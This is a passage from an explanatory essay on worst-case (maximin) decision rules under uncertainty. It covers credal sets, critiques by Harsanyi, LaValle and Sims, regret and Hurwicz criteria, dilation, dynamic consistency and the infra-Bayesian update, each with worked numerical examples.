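Uncertainty aversion adds that mixing two actions can raise the value above the average of the two but can't lower it, so $V$ is concave. A concave function that also behaves this way with sure amounts is always the minimum of a family of linear functions. Each linear function puts a weight on every state. The weights can't be negative, since better results never make an action worse, and they add up to 1, since a sure amount $c$ is worth $c$. Each linear function is therefore an expected value under some probability distribution, and

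$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

Under full independence, mixing could never raise the value above the average. $V$ would then be linear, so the set $C$ would contain only one distribution and the rule would reduce to ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that the agent's preferences determine the closed, convex set $C$ uniquely, unless the agent is indifferent between everything. Their proof uses lotteries with known chances, such as the coin toss. Emre Ozdenoren and colleagues later derived the same rule in Savage's setting, which has no such lotteries.

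The theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must choose by the worst case over some set, but it doesn't limit how wide the set may be. Hill discusses an agent that knows nothing about the unknown urn and lets the chance of drawing black range from 0 to 1. This agent would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn, which seems far too cautious. The usual reply is that the set represents the agent's beliefs, which can go beyond the information it has. An agent whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 would bet on the unknown urn instead.

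But nobody can then tell whether the agent's range is narrow because of its beliefs about the urn or because it doesn't much mind uncertainty. This is awkward for public decisions in which scientists supply the facts and officials supply the values. Hill proposes giving the agent several nested sets and having it use a wider one when more is at stake. It might use a range of 0.4 to 0.6 when betting a coin and 0.1 to 0.9 when betting a house. The nested sets then represent its beliefs, and the rule for choosing among them represents its caution.

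A Bayesian can also account for the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment without using the worst case. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, separates the chance within a model from the uncertainty about which model is true, and allows an agent to dislike the second more. Suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to be 30% or 70% black, and the agent values a bet by averaging the square roots of its two expected values. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.692, compared with 0.707 for the known urn, so the agent prefers the known urn whichever colour it bets on. Ellsberg's results are therefore evidence against plain expected utility, but they don't show that maximin should replace it.

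### A better job in Chicago

Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. The one in Chicago is much better, but taking it means flying there.

| | The plane would crash | The plane would land safely |
|---|---|---|
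| Stay in New York | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Fly to Chicago | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

The worst result of flying is death and the worst result of staying is a poor job, so the maximin choice is to stay. Suppose the poor job is worth 1, the excellent job 2 and death minus one million. If the chance of a crash is one in ten million, flying is worth about 1.9 on average, nearly twice as much as staying. The maximin choice is still to stay, and would be even if the chance of a crash were one in a trillion. Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to let an unlikely event decide everything, however small its probability. He adds that someone who really followed the rule could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

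The example works against maximin over possible outcomes, but a credal set can reflect the safety record of airlines. If the record supports an upper limit of one in five million on the chance of a crash, the worst expected value of flying is 1.8 and the worst-case agent takes the job. An agent that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms treats known chances the same way an expected-utility agent does, so it doesn't refuse to fly merely because a crash is possible.

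Harsanyi also had to assume that nobody dies of other causes in New York. If the job-seeker might be hit by a car there, the worst case is death in both cities. Maximin over outcomes then ranks the two jobs equally, which makes it too coarse rather than too cautious.

Harsanyi agreed with Rawls that maximin is sometimes sensible, but argued that this happens only when it does about as well as expected utility. When the two rules lead to very different results, he argued, expected utility is always the reasonable one. His examples support this when we have a good idea of the probabilities, as with flights, but less well when we don't, because calculating a choice's expected utility requires the disputed probabilities.

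### Cash or a cheque

Another objection is that worst-case agents implicitly assign probabilities. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, gives the example of a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros that may bounce. A maximin agent takes the cash, since the cheque could be worth nothing. The agent can't use the fact that the friend is rich and careful with money.

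If the cheque is good with probability $q$, it is worth $1000q$ euros on average. The agent's better option is then worth the larger of 1 and $1000q$ euros, which is lowest when $q$ is 0.001 or less. Those values are the least favourable priors, and taking the cash is a best choice under each of them. The worst-case agent therefore behaves like an expected-utility agent who is at least 99.9% sure that the cheque will bounce. LaValle asks what could justify that belief.

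This is an instance of Wald's general result. In its simplest form, the agent has finitely many actions, nature has finitely many states, and the agent may choose at random. If $m$ is a random way of choosing and $P$ a prior over states, then

$$\max_m\ \min_s\ v(m,s)\;=\;\min_P\ \max_a\ \sum_s P(s)\,v(a,s).$$

The left side is the most the agent can guarantee, and the right side is the best it can expect under the least favourable prior. Because the two are equal, the worst-case choice is also a best choice under that prior.

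Both conditions matter. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.4, bet on black from the unknown urn or bet on white from it. If the agent can't randomize and any proportion is possible, an agent using maximin takes the 0.4. No prior supports this choice, because under every prior one of the two bets has an expected payoff of at least 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to pick the colour guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5, which is the highest available if black and white are equally likely. LaValle's statement that "virtually any" worst-case decision matches some prior therefore needs this qualification.

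The result can also fail with infinitely many options. Suppose the agent and nature each name a whole number, and the agent wins if its number is larger. The agent can't guarantee any chance of winning, because however it picks its number, nature might have named one that the agent is very unlikely to exceed. But given any particular prior over nature's number, the agent can name a number large enough to win almost certainly. Wald's theory needs extra conditions to exclude such games.

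A defender of maximin can reply that the agent doesn't believe the least favourable prior, which only summarises the possibilities the guarantee has to cover. But an absurd prior still suggests that the model has left out something the agent knows. If the agent is confident that at least 95% of cheques like this one clear, and its credal set reflects this, the cheque's lower expectation is 950 euros and the agent takes it.

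### Are the implied priors absurd?

The economist Sims recommends using worst-case methods in roughly this way. His *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) responds to economists who used them to advise central banks. He sees maximin as a shortcut for generating a prior that the decision-maker might not have considered. A prior that is plausible on reflection may reveal a neglected danger, but the decision-maker should discard the result if the prior obviously makes no sense. Sims adds that a central bank has less excuse for taking shortcuts than a consumer choosing a washing machine.

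Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, tested the complaint by calculating such priors. They took four models of the euro area's economy in use at the European Central Bank and looked for a rule that sets the interest rate from its previous level, inflation and output. They measured a policy's loss as a weighted sum of the variability of inflation, output and changes in the interest rate. They compared the minimax policy with one chosen by giving each model a probability of 25%.

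| Weight on steady output | Reduction in worst-case loss | Increase in average loss | Implied probability of the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 96.1% |

The minimax policy was almost entirely a policy for the model in which inflation was hardest to control. Two of the other models had an implied probability of zero. Kuester and Wieland concede that most policymakers would find these priors too extreme, although they think minimax would still appeal to someone unwilling to assign any probabilities. They also found that, under this policy, a slight mistake in how strongly the bank responded to the previous interest rate could cause much larger losses in another of the models.

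One suggested compromise is to minimize a weighted average of the expected loss and the worst loss. If a policymaker is almost certain of one model but gives half the weight to the worst case, the implied probabilities are 50% for the favoured model and between 48% and 50% for the hardest one. This is easier to defend, but the policymaker must choose the weight as well as the prior.

Sims's second complaint was that economists were taking the worst case over minor technical uncertainties while treating much larger ones as settled. Implied priors can't reveal this kind of omission. One of his examples was whether inflation affects output in the long run. All four of Kuester and Wieland's models assume that it doesn't, so a policy that is robust across them gives no protection if that assumption is wrong. Onatski and Williams (2003) found that different assumptions about the uncertainty can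 lead to drastically different "robust" policies. The choice of uncertainty set can therefore matter as much as the decision rule. Under some robust rules, for example, central banks would react aggressively, which Onatski and Williams traced largely to too much emphasis on uncertainty about slow economic movements.

Sims also warned that a worst-case agent can lose money to a Dutch book if it applies the rule to each choice separately. Suppose an agent owns two tickets on the unknown urn. One pays 1 if the ball is black and the other pays 1 if it is white, so together they are worth 1. If the probability of black ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each ticket has a worst-case expected value of 0.3. A trader offers 0.4 for the black ticket and then 0.4 for the white one. An agent that considers each ticket alone accepts both offers and ends up with 0.8 instead of 1.

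The agent avoids this loss if it counts what it already owns. Before the first sale, its holdings are certain to pay 1. Afterwards it would have 0.4 and the white ticket, which together are worth 0.7 in the worst case, so it refuses to sell. A worst-case agent therefore has to evaluate everything it holds, whereas an expected-utility agent whose utility is linear in money can price each ticket separately. This is a practical disadvantage, and it gets worse when the agent learns between choices.

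### Strokes and meteors

If any disaster is possible, a worst-case agent may seem to base every choice on it. LaValle describes a robot that measures its distance from a wall with a sonar sensor, which occasionally misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. A logical model that allows for this may make the sensor useless, since any reading could be wrong by any amount. If the designer excludes the large errors to make the sensor useful, the robot's guarantees no longer cover everything that can happen.

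The same worry applies to people, who might have a stroke at any moment. Kosoy replies that an agent can learn a law limiting the chance of a stroke, and this reply also applies to the sonar. If the robot learns a law that at most 2% of readings fail, it can use the other 98%, even if it assumes the worst about when the failures come.

Some disasters are too rare for an agent to learn a limit from experience. Suppose an agent is playing a gambling machine, and a meteor might be about to hit the building. The agent gives a weight of 0.95 to a law under which the machine works normally, and 0.05 to a law under which anything can happen. Under the second law, the worst case is that the meteor strikes whatever the agent does. If a strike is worth −1,000, the second law subtracts 50 from the value of every policy. The ranking of the policies stays the same, so the agent plays as it would if it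 had never considered the meteor. The same is true of any disaster that no action can prevent or soften, however terrible it is.

A critic might object that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, keep their value even if the meteor hits. Suppose playing at once earns 50 in the normal case and nothing if the meteor hits. Saying a long goodbye before playing reduces the winnings to 49, but is worth 2 if the meteor hits.

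| | Normal case | Meteor | Weighted, 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play at once | 50 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Long farewell, then play | 49 | 2 | 46.65 |
| Quick phone call, then play | 49.9 | 2 | 47.505 |

An agent that pooled the two laws and took a single worst case would compare actions using only the meteor column, so it would always say goodbye. The weighted agent plays at once unless saying goodbye gives up very little, as with the phone call. This seems a reasonable response to a 5% chance of a meteor.

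The reply depends on the weights, and it doesn't cover disasters that the agent believes it could prevent. Suppose a law with a weight of 0.001 predicts a loss of 10,000 unless the agent performs some pointless ritual that loses it 1. Performing the ritual adds 10 to the weighted sum, which outweighs the loss of 1, so the agent performs it. An expected-utility agent with the same belief would do so too. Tiny chances of enormous losses are therefore a problem for both expected utility and the weighted worst-case rule.

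### Regret and the best case

An agent without probabilities doesn't have to use maximin. *Minimax regret* compares each result with the best available result in the same state, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a different rule in 1951, which scores an action by a mixture of its worst and best results:

$$\alpha\times\text{worst}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{best}.$$

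With $\alpha=1$ this is maximin, and a lower value of $\alpha$ makes the agent more optimistic.

Suppose a stallholder has to decide what to sell tomorrow without a weather forecast. The table shows each product's profit and its score under each rule. The last column shows how regret changes once umbrellas are also for sale.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun | Worst | Equal-chance average | Hurwicz, α = ½ | Largest regret, no umbrellas | Largest regret, with umbrellas |
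|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Sandwiches | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Umbrellas | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | – | 12 |

Maximin picks coffee and Hurwicz's rule picks ice cream. Minimax regret picks sandwiches, as does expected utility if the three kinds of weather are equally likely. Sandwiches are a sensible compromise because, whatever the weather, they never fall more than 4 short of the best product.

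This advantage disappears when a supplier offers umbrellas. Umbrellas are not the best choice under any of the rules, but they would earn 11 in the rain, so selling sandwiches on a rainy day now carries a regret of 9. The largest regret for coffee is still 8, so the regret rule now favors coffee over sandwiches. Critics think it is irrational for the choice between two options to depend on a third that the stallholder will reject. A defender can reply that a missed opportunity counts only if it was available, so the list of options should matter. That reply suits someone who will have to justify the decision afterwards, but it is hard to accept for a machine whose designer could add useless options to its list or delete them.

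Hurwicz's rule doesn't have this problem with umbrellas, but it ignores every result between the best and the worst. Ice cream would get the same score even if it also earned 12 on cloudy days, which would make it a much better product.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains how Hurwicz, later with Kenneth Arrow, showed that this defect is hard to avoid. One of their conditions is that relabelling the states makes no difference, which seems right for an agent with no idea which state is more likely. Another is that merging two states makes no difference if each option pays the same in both. Suppose ice cream earns 0 in rain, 0 in cloud and 12 in sun, while another product earns 12, 12 and 0. Each earns the same in rain as in cloud, so we can merge these states into "not sunny". Ice cream then earns 0 and 12, the other product earns 12 and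 0, and relabelling makes them equal. Relabelling the original three states also makes 12, 12 and 0 equal to 0, 12 and 12. The agent must therefore be indifferent between earning 12 only in sun and earning 12 in both cloud and sun.

If preferences must also be transitive and better results must never make an option worse, only the best and worst results can affect the choice. If the agent must also strictly prefer an option that is sometimes better and never worse than another, the conditions contradict each other. An agent with no information must therefore either let its decisions depend on how someone happened to divide up the states, as happens with a uniform distribution, or ignore every result between the best and the worst.

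This result does not apply to a credal set, because a credal set contains information that distinguishes the states. If the stallholder knows only that the chance of rain is at most 30%, sandwiches have a lower expectation of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2, compared with 4 for coffee and 0 for ice cream. Sandwiches are now the maximin choice, and would remain so for any upper limit on the chance of rain below two thirds.

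### When should a regulator use maximin?

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks when officials should regulate by the worst case. He starts from Rawls, who thought maximin was plausible when three conditions hold together, not for every decision: the agent has no reliable probabilities, it cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the alternatives could lead to results it can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One gives you \$100 or gets you shot, and the other gives you \$50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, it would be reckless to take the first for an extra \$50.

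Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Sunstein points out that this requires some judgment of probability, since an official who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must think it very unlikely.

One objection is that Rawls's conditions make maximin trivial, because anyone would accept a tiny loss to avoid a possible catastrophe. Sunstein largely accepts this. Real precautions require large sacrifices, so a useful rule must cover cases where the agent cares a lot about the gains it would give up.

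Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful result and otherwise ends terribly, while the other is certain to end badly, but less so than the first option's worst case. Maximin selects the second. Sunstein answers that the example supplies probabilities, and the argument for maximin applies only when there are none. He concedes that the objection has force when officials know a range of probabilities. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as preventing it, and its chance is between 0.02% and 0.05%. The expected loss is then at most half the cost of prevention. Applying maximin to the possible outcomes would still favor prevention, but applying it to the expected values would not.

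Milton Friedman and others denied that such ignorance exists, arguing that we can infer probabilities from anyone's choices. Sunstein replies that we could do the same for his two Labradors, whose reactions to cars and strange noises reveal judgments about danger. It doesn't follow that the dogs know the chances, or that a person should act on a number just because it can be inferred from their behaviour. This answers the claim that uncertainty is unreal, but it doesn't answer Savage's argument, which is about how a rational agent's choices should be consistent with one another.

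Sunstein gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often put bounds on the probabilities, and sometimes they can decide without them. If a rule costs \$100 million and its benefits are between \$150 million and \$5 billion, it is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the low end.

For the remaining cases, Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much the agent loses by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of \$2 billion a year or a net loss of \$10 million. Under maximin, officials would ban it to avoid the loss. Sunstein would allow it if society can easily bear \$10 million. Officials using minimax regret would also allow it, since a ban risks missing out on \$2 billion. If the possible loss were a matter of life and death, Sunstein would find maximin much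 more attractive. His test requires officials to estimate how much better or worse each result is, but not how likely it is.

Maximin can also leave a society with no money to prevent likely harms. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on eliminating one of the catastrophes, it can't do anything about the disasters that are almost certain. He finds some support for a more moderate rule in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing income. Most rejected both maximin and maximizing the average alone, and chose to maximize the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. The shields described earlier combine a minimum with an average in a similar way.

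A minimum of this kind is little help in choosing between options when each might lead to a catastrophe or an enormous benefit. Sunstein's examples include artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst scenarios could mean giving up great gains in health, safety and wealth. He thinks no simple rule can decide such cases. When waiting for more information would be unwise, he considers strong precautions reasonable, and accepts that some will prove unnecessary.

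## Does a worst-case agent keep to its own plans as it learns?

An expected-utility agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information, because it can always ignore what it hears. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) credits this result to Ramsey and Good, and notes that it can fail for an agent with a set of distributions. Such an agent may lose by learning something, and may even pay to avoid hearing it.

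### Two coins

Someone tosses two coins independently. Coin X is fair, and coin Y lands heads with an unknown probability $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can keep a sure 0.4 or take a bet that pays 1 if X lands heads. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 whatever $q$ is, so a worst-case agent takes it.

Now suppose the agent first hears whether the coins match, and nothing else. Both land heads with probability $q/2$ and both land tails with probability $(1-q)/2$, so the chance of a match is one half for every $q$. After a match,

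$$P(\text{X heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{q/2}{q/2+(1-q)/2}=q,$$

and after a mismatch the chance of heads is $1-q$. An agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its credal set separately now has a range from 0 to 1, whichever answer it hears. The worst expected value of the bet is therefore 0, and the agent keeps the 0.4.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. The chance of heads was exactly one half before the news, and every possible answer makes it less precise. The news is evidence about X, but whether it favors heads or tails depends on $q$. A match is strong evidence for heads if $q$ is 0.9 and for tails if $q$ is 0.1.

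The agent expects 0.5 if it hears nothing and ends up with 0.4 if it hears either answer, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer. But hearing it couldn't hurt an agent that knew $q$. If $q$ were 0.9, for example, that agent would bet only after a match and earn 0.65 on average. The table gives the expected value of each plan before the agent hears the answer.

| Plan | $q=0$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=1$ | Worst |
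|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet only after a match | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Never bet | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to bet regardless of the answer, but the agent abandons that plan after hearing either answer. It therefore lacks *dynamic consistency*, which means still wanting to follow an earlier plan after learning something the plan allowed for.

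An agent that doesn't foresee its own change of mind can lose money for certain. Suppose the bet is open only to agents that pay 0.05 and hear the answer first. A naive agent expects 0.45 from paying and then betting, so it pays. After hearing the answer, it refuses the bet and keeps the 0.4, which leaves it with 0.35 after the fee instead of the 0.4 it would have had by doing nothing. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it will refuse the bet, so it doesn't pay. It avoids the certain loss, but it would also pay to avoid hearing the answer.

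### Choosing a set that prevents the conflict

One response is to restrict the credal sets an agent may have. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, consider agents that follow the axioms for maximin after every possible observation and care only about what can still happen. They prove that such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its credal set is *rectangular* and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

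To test whether a set is rectangular, take any three distributions $m$, $p$ and $p'$ from it. Use $m$ for the chance of each answer, $p$ for what follows a match and $p'$ for what follows a mismatch:

$$m(\text{match})\,p(\cdot\mid\text{match})+m(\text{mismatch})\,p'(\cdot\mid\text{mismatch}).$$

The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution built this way. The set for the two coins isn't rectangular. Let $p$ be the distribution with $q=0$ and $p'$ the one with $q=1$. Under $p$, Y always lands tails, so a match means X landed tails. Under $p'$, Y always lands heads, so a mismatch also means X landed tails. If we use $p$ after a match and $p'$ after a mismatch, the combined distribution makes X always land tails. It isn't in the set, because X is fair.

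An agent can become consistent by enlarging its set until the set is rectangular, but it then stops using the one probability it knew. The bet's worst expected value becomes 0 both before and after the news, so the agent plans to keep the 0.4 and never changes its mind.

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this problem in an example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and the agent puts the chance of blue between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or green" has a worst-case probability of 1/2, so the agent prefers the first. Now suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is green before the bet is settled. In the smallest rectangular set that contains its original beliefs, the first bet has a worst-case probability of only 4/9 and the second still has 1/2, so the agent now prefers the second.

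Their defence is that the set of distributions an agent uses for choosing can be larger than the set of laws it considers possible, because the larger set also reflects the agent's reasoning backwards from its later choices. This explains where the extra distributions come from, but the agent still turns down a good bet.

Rectangularity costs much less when the uncertainty arises afresh at each step. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by 1 each period, where the chance of moving up lies somewhere in a fixed range and can differ from one period to the next. The robot crossing the road was in the same position. With a rectangular set, an agent can use the backward calculation that makes robust Markov decision processes manageable:

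$$V_t=\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_m\big[u_t+\beta V_{t+1}\big].$$

Here $u_t$ is the value received at time $t$, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $m$ ranges over the agent's distributions for the next step only.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will observe. If the agent sees how coin Y landed, instead of hearing whether the coins match, its original set is rectangular, because X has an even chance of heads after either result. To use this response, a designer therefore has to know the order in which information will arrive, which is difficult in an unfamiliar place.

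The restrictions remain under more general rules than maximin. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that any agent that values plans step by step must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, under a standard assumption about preferring better outcomes over time. Adding the same sure amount to every outcome can't make such an agent bolder or more cautious, so it can't, for example, tolerate more uncertainty as it gets richer.

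*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2011), by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, offers a way to tell when the larger set is appropriate. It treats the agent's problem as a game against a bookmaker who picks a distribution from the agent's credal set. They argue that the agent becomes inconsistent when it plays one game while planning and a different one after the news. In the first game, the bookmaker picks $q$ before anyone knows whether the coins match, so the agent can guarantee 0.5 by ignoring the answer. In the second, the bookmaker picks after hearing the answer, and can make the bet worthless by choosing $q=0$ after a match and $q=1$ after a mismatch. If the agent is playing the second game, keeping the 0.4 is correct from the start.

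A real coin's bias is fixed before anyone tosses it, so the first game better describes the two coins. The second game suits an opponent who can react to the same news as the agent. An agent that updates each distribution separately is in effect preparing for that opponent, even when there isn't one.

### Following the original plan

The agent could instead choose the best plan at the start and follow it. With the two coins, it would bet after either answer and have an expected payoff of 0.5 for every $q$. It would have no reason to avoid the news and wouldn't have to pretend that X might be biased.

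This agent has to plan for everything it might observe. After 20 yes-or-no observations there are about a million possible histories, and a complete plan needs an action for each. A Bayesian agent can wait and calculate only for the history that occurs, which may be exponentially easier. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make this argument in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), and first made it in a 2008 draft called *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*.

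A stored plan also doesn't explain why the planned action is still right after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed an update rule that keeps the planned action optimal by discarding the distributions that would make the agent change its mind. After a match, the bet is worth $q$, so the agent would have to discard every value of $q$ below 0.4. After a mismatch, the bet is worth $1-q$, so the agent would have to discard every value above 0.6. Yet the coins match half the time whatever $q$ is, so learning whether they matched gives no evidence about $q$. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that an agent shouldn't reshape its beliefs to fit a choice it has already made.

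### Carrying forward what didn't happen

An agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update follows its original plan without discarding any distribution. The update records what the agent would have earned if it had observed something else.

Each member of the agent's set is now a pair, called an *affine measure* or *a-measure*. It consists of a distribution $\mu$ multiplied by a scale factor $\lambda$, and an offset $b$. It gives a plan with payoff $f$ the score

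$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b,$$

and the agent judges the plan by its lowest score over the set. An ordinary distribution has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. Aryal and colleagues write the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

$L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for others, and $g$ is the payoff of each history under the agent's plan. The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, without scaling their probabilities back up. The second part adds the expected payoff from the histories the observation has ruled out to the offset.

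Suppose the agent planned to bet after either answer and then hears that the coins match. After a mismatch, it would have won if X had landed heads and Y tails, which has probability $(1-q)/2$, so this is the new offset. The bet now scores

$$\frac q2+\frac{1-q}2=0.5$$

for every $q$. Keeping the 0.4 scores $0.5\times0.4+(1-q)/2$, which is 0.2 in the worst case, when $q=1$. The agent therefore bets, as planned. These are the same figures as in the first and third rows of the table of plans, because the agent is still comparing whole plans.

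The agent then rescales its scores so that a sure payoff of 0 scores 0 and a sure payoff of 1 scores 1. Here, rescaling doubles the scores, to 1 for the bet and 0.4 for keeping the money. The bet's score of 1 includes winnings from a mismatch that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean that the agent is certain to win.

The offset adds the same amount to every option when the set has only one distribution, so it changes no choice. When the set has several, their offsets differ and can change how the options rank. Aryal and colleagues also point out that the update is linear, so their program only needs to keep the corners of the set. For the two coins, these are the members with $q=0$ and $q=1$.

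*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy published under their forum names, Diffractor and Vanessa, explains why they needed the offset. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

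| Plan if the coin lands tails | Answer if it lands heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" in both cases. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that forgot about the other branch would have no reason to prefer either answer, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that carries the offset forward still prefers "tails". But if it had mistakenly planned to say "heads" when the coin landed tails, it should now say "heads" too.

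The right choice after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have done after tails, even though tails can no longer happen. This can lead to choices that look strange on their own. Suppose that, in the game with two coins, an agent has committed to betting after a mismatch and can choose between the bet and a sure 0.9 after a match. The sure payoff scores $0.45+(1-q)/2$, or 0.45 in the worst case, while the bet scores 0.5. The agent therefore turns down a sure 0.9 for a bet whose chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1.

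The agent makes this choice because of its commitment. If it could plan freely for both answers, it would take the 0.9 after a match and the 0.4 after a mismatch, a plan worth 0.65. The infra-Bayesian update makes the agent do what is best given the rest of its plan, so a mistake in one branch can affect its behaviour in another.

### Is changing plans irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these problems discredit the preferences that Ellsberg's urns were supposed to justify. They call a choice rational if the agent wouldn't regret it after hearing the full analysis, without learning any new facts. They argue that an agent would be embarrassed by its worst-case preferences if it were shown what they lead it to do over time.

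One of their examples is aimed at agents that do keep to their plans. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Before the draw, the agent can pay 3 to receive 10 if the drawn ball is yellow. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red to win 10.

If the agent pays, its best plan is to bet on red. It then has a 2/3 probability of winning, because it wins on red or yellow, and its expected payoff after the payment is 3.67. Betting on black would guarantee an expected payoff of only 0.33. If the price is 4, the agent doesn't pay, and its best plan is to bet on black, with an expected payoff of 3.33. In both cases it faces the same choice between black and red once it learns that the ball isn't yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the agent lets a sunk cost influence its decision,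 which economics teachers train their students not to do.

However, an agent that got the yellow prize for free would also bet on red, so the price isn't quite what makes the difference. Red and yellow together made a bet with known odds, and the agent sticks with red even after the yellow prize has become worthless. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether outcomes that can no longer happen should count, which is the question in dispute.

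Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that a theory of choice under uncertainty can fully keep only two of three properties: generality (the freedom to represent any attitude to uncertainty), *consequentialism* (the principle that choices should depend only on what can still happen), and dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider give up some generality. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, as the infra-Bayesian update does. Siniscalchi's own approach gives up dynamic consistency and has the agent anticipate its later choices.

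In his view, an agent that pays not to hear something is paying for commitment, not showing an aversion to information as such. If the agent with two coins could commit itself to betting, it could hear the answer and still expect 0.5, so it would have no reason to pay. Even a worst-case agent can gain from hearing the answer when less is unknown. If it knew that $q$ was at least 0.8, it could bet after a match and keep the 0.4 after a mismatch, with a worst expected value of 0.6.

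Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They accept that a player may want to commit to influence an opponent, and that a smoker may throw away cigarettes to resist a craving. But they argue that an agent constructs its own representation of uncertainty, so if it expects to disagree with itself later, it should change the representation. Siniscalchi answers that no rule of rationality requires this. In his view, if someone has considered the consequences and still holds the same preferences, a critic who finds them embarrassing is only expressing a taste. He agrees that naive agents are irrational, because they can end up with less in every possible state.

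Siniscalchi is right that an agent can accept these trade-offs without contradicting itself, but they can still leave it worse off. The sophisticated agent with two coins gets 0.4, while an agent that follows its plan expects 0.5 for every $q$. If a designer can easily make a program follow its plan, there is little reason to build one that has to avoid information.

Another reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, argues that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticisms don't apply to several newer models of choice under uncertainty. It also suggests that Ellsberg's urns are a poor setting for seeing why reasonable people might act cautiously when they don't know the probabilities.

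Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the urn choices differently. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than those who accept them, or can change the odds. Avoiding unknown odds is a good habit in such cases, and people may carry it over to experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. On this view, caution is sound strategy against a predictor like Omega but a mistake with an ordinary coin. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), they nevertheless credit the field's founders with exposing a real gap in Bayesian methods, which don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. Hill calls choice over time the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics, and notes that even if the Bayesian objections succeed, they must be weighed against the advantages of other approaches in handling evidence.

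## What if the new situation lies outside the model?

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still fail if the plan left out what actually happens. Maximin takes the worst case over a list of states, models or distributions that someone wrote or chose a program to generate, so it doesn't account for events missing from the list, however bad they are.

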